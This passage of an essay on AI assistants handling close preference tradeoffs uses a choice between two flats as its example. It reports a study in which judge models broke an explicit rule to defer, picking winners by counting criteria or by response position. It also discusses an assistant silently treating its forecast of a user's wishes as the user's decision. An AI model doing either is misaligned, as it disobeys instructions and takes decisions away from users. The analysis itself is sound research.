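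A margin this thin doesn't justify choosing flat A over flat B. The largest regret is more useful because it limits what a wrong pick could cost. *RIGA* (2023) describes a procedure that keeps asking questions until the smallest worst-case regret falls below a set tolerance. If that regret reaches zero, the chosen option is best at every admissible weight. An assistant could also use a tolerance to decide when to leave the choice to the tenant. If a wrong pick could cost at most $2 a month, the assistant should pick. Here it could cost $80 a month, or $960 over a year's lease, and most tenants would want a say.

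An assistant can pass such a test without having learned the user's weights. If the options were two nearly identical flats, for example, it would pass whatever the user wanted. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* points out that a limit on regret for one set of options generally doesn't carry over to another.

### When a model fills the gap without saying so

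Language models often pick a winner that the stated criteria don't support. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion, a definite verdict that depends on a tradeoff nobody has stated. They tested for it in November 2026 with TradeoffBench, a benchmark for models that judge other models' responses. A judge that must weigh completeness against brevity with no stated tradeoff is in much the same position as an assistant comparing rent and commuting time, though the benchmark doesn't test advice to users.

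The responses answered simple problems, such as sums and unit conversions, and passed or failed on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In the main test, the models saw only which response did better on each criterion. They were not allowed to invent weights or count criteria, and had to answer "underdetermined" whenever each response did better on at least one criterion.

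Six models running without reasoning broke this rule in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. All six answered correctly whenever the responses were equal or one was better outright, which shows that they could read the scores.

The researchers then swapped the order of the responses. In 577 cases a model picked the same response both times, and it was always the one that had won on more criteria, even though the instructions had banned that as a reason. Counting like this would make the choice of flat depend on how the assistant lists the attributes. With rent and commuting time as the two attributes, the flats tie at one each, but if the journeys to work and home are listed separately, flat B wins by two to one. Order also mattered, and one model, GLM-4-9B, chose whichever response was in a particular position in 766 of the 1,345 conflicts.

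Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments of bare scores. They also got all 3,402 easy comparisons right, so they hadn't simply learned to defer.

Reasoning helped less when nobody had specified a rule. GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model, made 400 judgments by reading the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. When told to defer on conflicts, it never picked a winner. When the prompt didn't specify the tradeoffs, it picked one in 176 judgments. In 119 of those, or 29.8% of all 400, it didn't state the tradeoff it relied on. The two prompts also specified different output formats, which may account for some of the change. Still, more reasoning about the scores can't determine how much brevity is worth, because the scores don't contain that information.

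A model can also follow the rule but still miss a conflict because it scores the options wrongly. Pan and colleagues tested models on 23 pairs of responses in which four people had all seen the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Even with the rule in the prompt, GPT-6.1-sol declared a winner in 16 of 45 judgments, and another model did so in 25 of 29. Each time, the model had scored one response as better outright. An assistant could make the same mistake when scoring noise or daylight, which are harder to check than rent or journey times.

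Other people's scores are a poor substitute for the user's own. In a larger set of human ratings, the same rule contradicted a person's overall verdict in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that person's scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average scores of three other raters. An assistant that took its noise scores from other tenants' reviews might find a clear winner that this user would reject.

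### Declaring part of the tradeoff

An assistant can state a partial tradeoff, which is less than an exact weight but more than no weight at all, and see which choices it settles. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, a collection of comparisons in which people judged AI responses on four criteria and chose an overall winner. They first declared a winner only when one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, which settled 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons.

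They then declared that each criterion had a weight between 0.2 and 0.4. A response that wins on three criteria and loses on one now wins overall, because the three together weigh at least 0.6 and the other at most 0.4. A response that wins on two, loses on one and ties on the last doesn't, because the two it wins might together weigh only 0.4, and the one it loses might also weigh 0.4.

The declaration settled another 2.5% of comparisons. In these, the verdict differed from the person's own overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% where one response was better outright. Many users would accept an error rate that low to avoid a question, but the declaration settled few extra comparisons, and the people who scored the criteria probably also had their overall choice in mind. Flats are likely to be harder, since those that are both cheaper and closer to work tend to be rented quickly,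 leaving mostly choices between a lower rent and a shorter commute.

Errors were more common when the researchers inferred the limits on each rater's weights from that rater's own choices. Using up to four earlier choices from each of 80 raters settled 110 more comparisons, but 16 of the 106 results that could be checked (15.1%) contradicted the rater's verdict. Two raters had made choices that no set of weights could fit. With up to eight choices each, there were four such raters, and the method settled slightly fewer comparisons.

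For the flats, a declared tradeoff might be "assuming you would pay no more than $13 a month to save a minute". Flat A is then the better choice at every weight the assumption allows. The user can see the assumption and reject it, which they couldn't do if the assistant recommended flat A without stating it.

### The case against deferring

People use assistants to save effort, but an assistant that followed the every-weight rule strictly would return every close call, however trivial. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats staying silent, asking, assisting and acting as alternatives to weigh against one another, with penalties for interrupting and for asking. On that view, an assistant should defer only when doing so is better than the alternatives. To avoid having trivial choices returned, the user could set a tolerance, such as telling the assistant to settle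 anything that can't cost them more than $20 a month and to return the rest.

Postponement is a more serious worry, because people tend to put off choices that involve conflict. Tversky and the psychologist Eldar Shafir showed this in *Choice Under Conflict* (1992). They asked people to imagine passing a shop with a one-day sale on CD players:

| On sale | Would buy one | Would wait |
|---|---|---|
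| A popular Sony for $99 | 66% | 34% |
| The Sony, and a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169 | 54% | 46% |
| The Sony, and an inferior Aiwa for $105 | 76% | 24% |

Adding a second good offer made people more likely to leave with nothing, but adding a poor one did not, so the number of options wasn't the cause. In another experiment, students considered pairs of bets, or pairs of apartments that differed in rent and distance from campus. They asked to see another option 64% of the time when the pair involved a tradeoff, compared with 40% when one option was plainly better.

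Choosing between flats A and B is the kind of conflict that made people wait, and a tenant who waits may lose both. Waiting is sometimes right, since a better flat may come up, but people easily put things off and then never do them. In the same paper, Tversky and Shafir offered students $5 to fill in a questionnaire, and 60% returned it when they had five days, 42% when they had three weeks and 25% when they had no deadline. An assistant that leaves the choice open should therefore say when the decision is due.

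Some users want the assistant to choose, and asking someone who has said "choose for me" to pick between two flats ignores a clear instruction. But the assistant can't assume it has this permission. A user who accepts every film it suggests has not authorised it to sign a lease. Tang and colleagues argue that an assistant must verify permission instead of inferring it from behaviour, and should keep a record of what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when.

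The last objection is that a shortlist itself influences the choice. Preselecting an option on a medical form changed what many patients chose, and the order of a list may matter too. Keeping flat C on the list, even though nobody should take it, would make flat A the middle option on both rent and commuting time. The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson found in 1989 that people tend to favour a middle option, so dropping flat C removes that push towards flat A.

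The assistant can't remove every influence of this kind, and the order of the list might decide the choice for a user close to the cut-off. But this is a weak reason to pick a flat for the user, because a recommendation probably influences people more than a list does. It is a better reason to take care over the list and over what happens if the user never replies. For example, if the assistant applies for flat A unless the user says otherwise, flat A becomes the default.

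### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

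*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passages most relevant to the problem of the flats. They warn against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its forecast of their eventual choice "as a decision the user has already made". An assistant that averaged the user's answers to 0.55 and applied for flat A would be treating its forecast as the user's decision.

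The rules are less definite about when to ask. Under the previous version (OpenAI, 2025), models were supposed to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In Mowshowitz's summary of the new version, a model facing an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities if it can and seek clarification as needed. It should also use what it remembers about a user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the current request. Returning both flats fits this advice, but so would asking another question. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle hard cases. The choice between two flats, each with a largest regret of $80, would make a better example.

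Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, includes an instruction, quoted by The Decoder, to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". An unofficial *Glossary* of the document explains autonomy as respecting people's right to make their own informed decisions about matters within their own lives. Where to live is such a matter, and so is whether to let an assistant choose. Respect for autonomy therefore supports leaving the choice to a user who wants to make it and deciding for a user who wants the assistant to choose.

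KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. Tests like TradeoffBench are therefore better evidence of what models do than the companies' documents, which are evidence of what the developers want.

### A reply that returns the choice

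A reply that only listed the two flats would leave the user where they started. A more useful one gives the tradeoff rate at which the advice changes:

> Flat A costs $1,400 a month and is 50 minutes from work. Flat B costs $1,800 and is 20 minutes away. With flat B you would pay $400 more a month and save 30 minutes each way, which comes to $13.33 a month for each minute. Flat B is the better choice if a minute is worth more than that to you, and flat A is if it's worth less. Your earlier answers valued a minute at $10.67, which favors flat A, and at $16, which favors flat B. I left out flat C ($1,350, 60 minutes) because both answers put it behind flat A. Both landlords need an answer by noon on Thursday, and I won't apply for either flat unless you ask me to.

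The user can see why the assistant hasn't chosen, which flat it removed and what will happen if they do nothing.

The rate may be hard to judge on its own. The $13.33 buys a minute twice every working day for a month, but it sounds absurd if the user doesn't notice that. For someone who commutes 20 days a month, flat B saves 20 hours for $400, or $20 an hour. The hourly figure is easier to picture, though it may prompt the user to compare it with their hourly wage, which isn't necessarily what their free time is worth to them. Both rates are also in dollars, which could draw attention to the rent. Giving the totals, $400 and 20 hours, side by side lets the user start from either.

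If the user takes flat B, the assistant has learned that w was below 0.545 when they read that reply, so the admissible weights now run from 0.5 to 0.545. If flat B falls through, the assistant can use that range to rank the remaining flats. It should record the date and the wording with the range, and check again if the user is still looking a month later.
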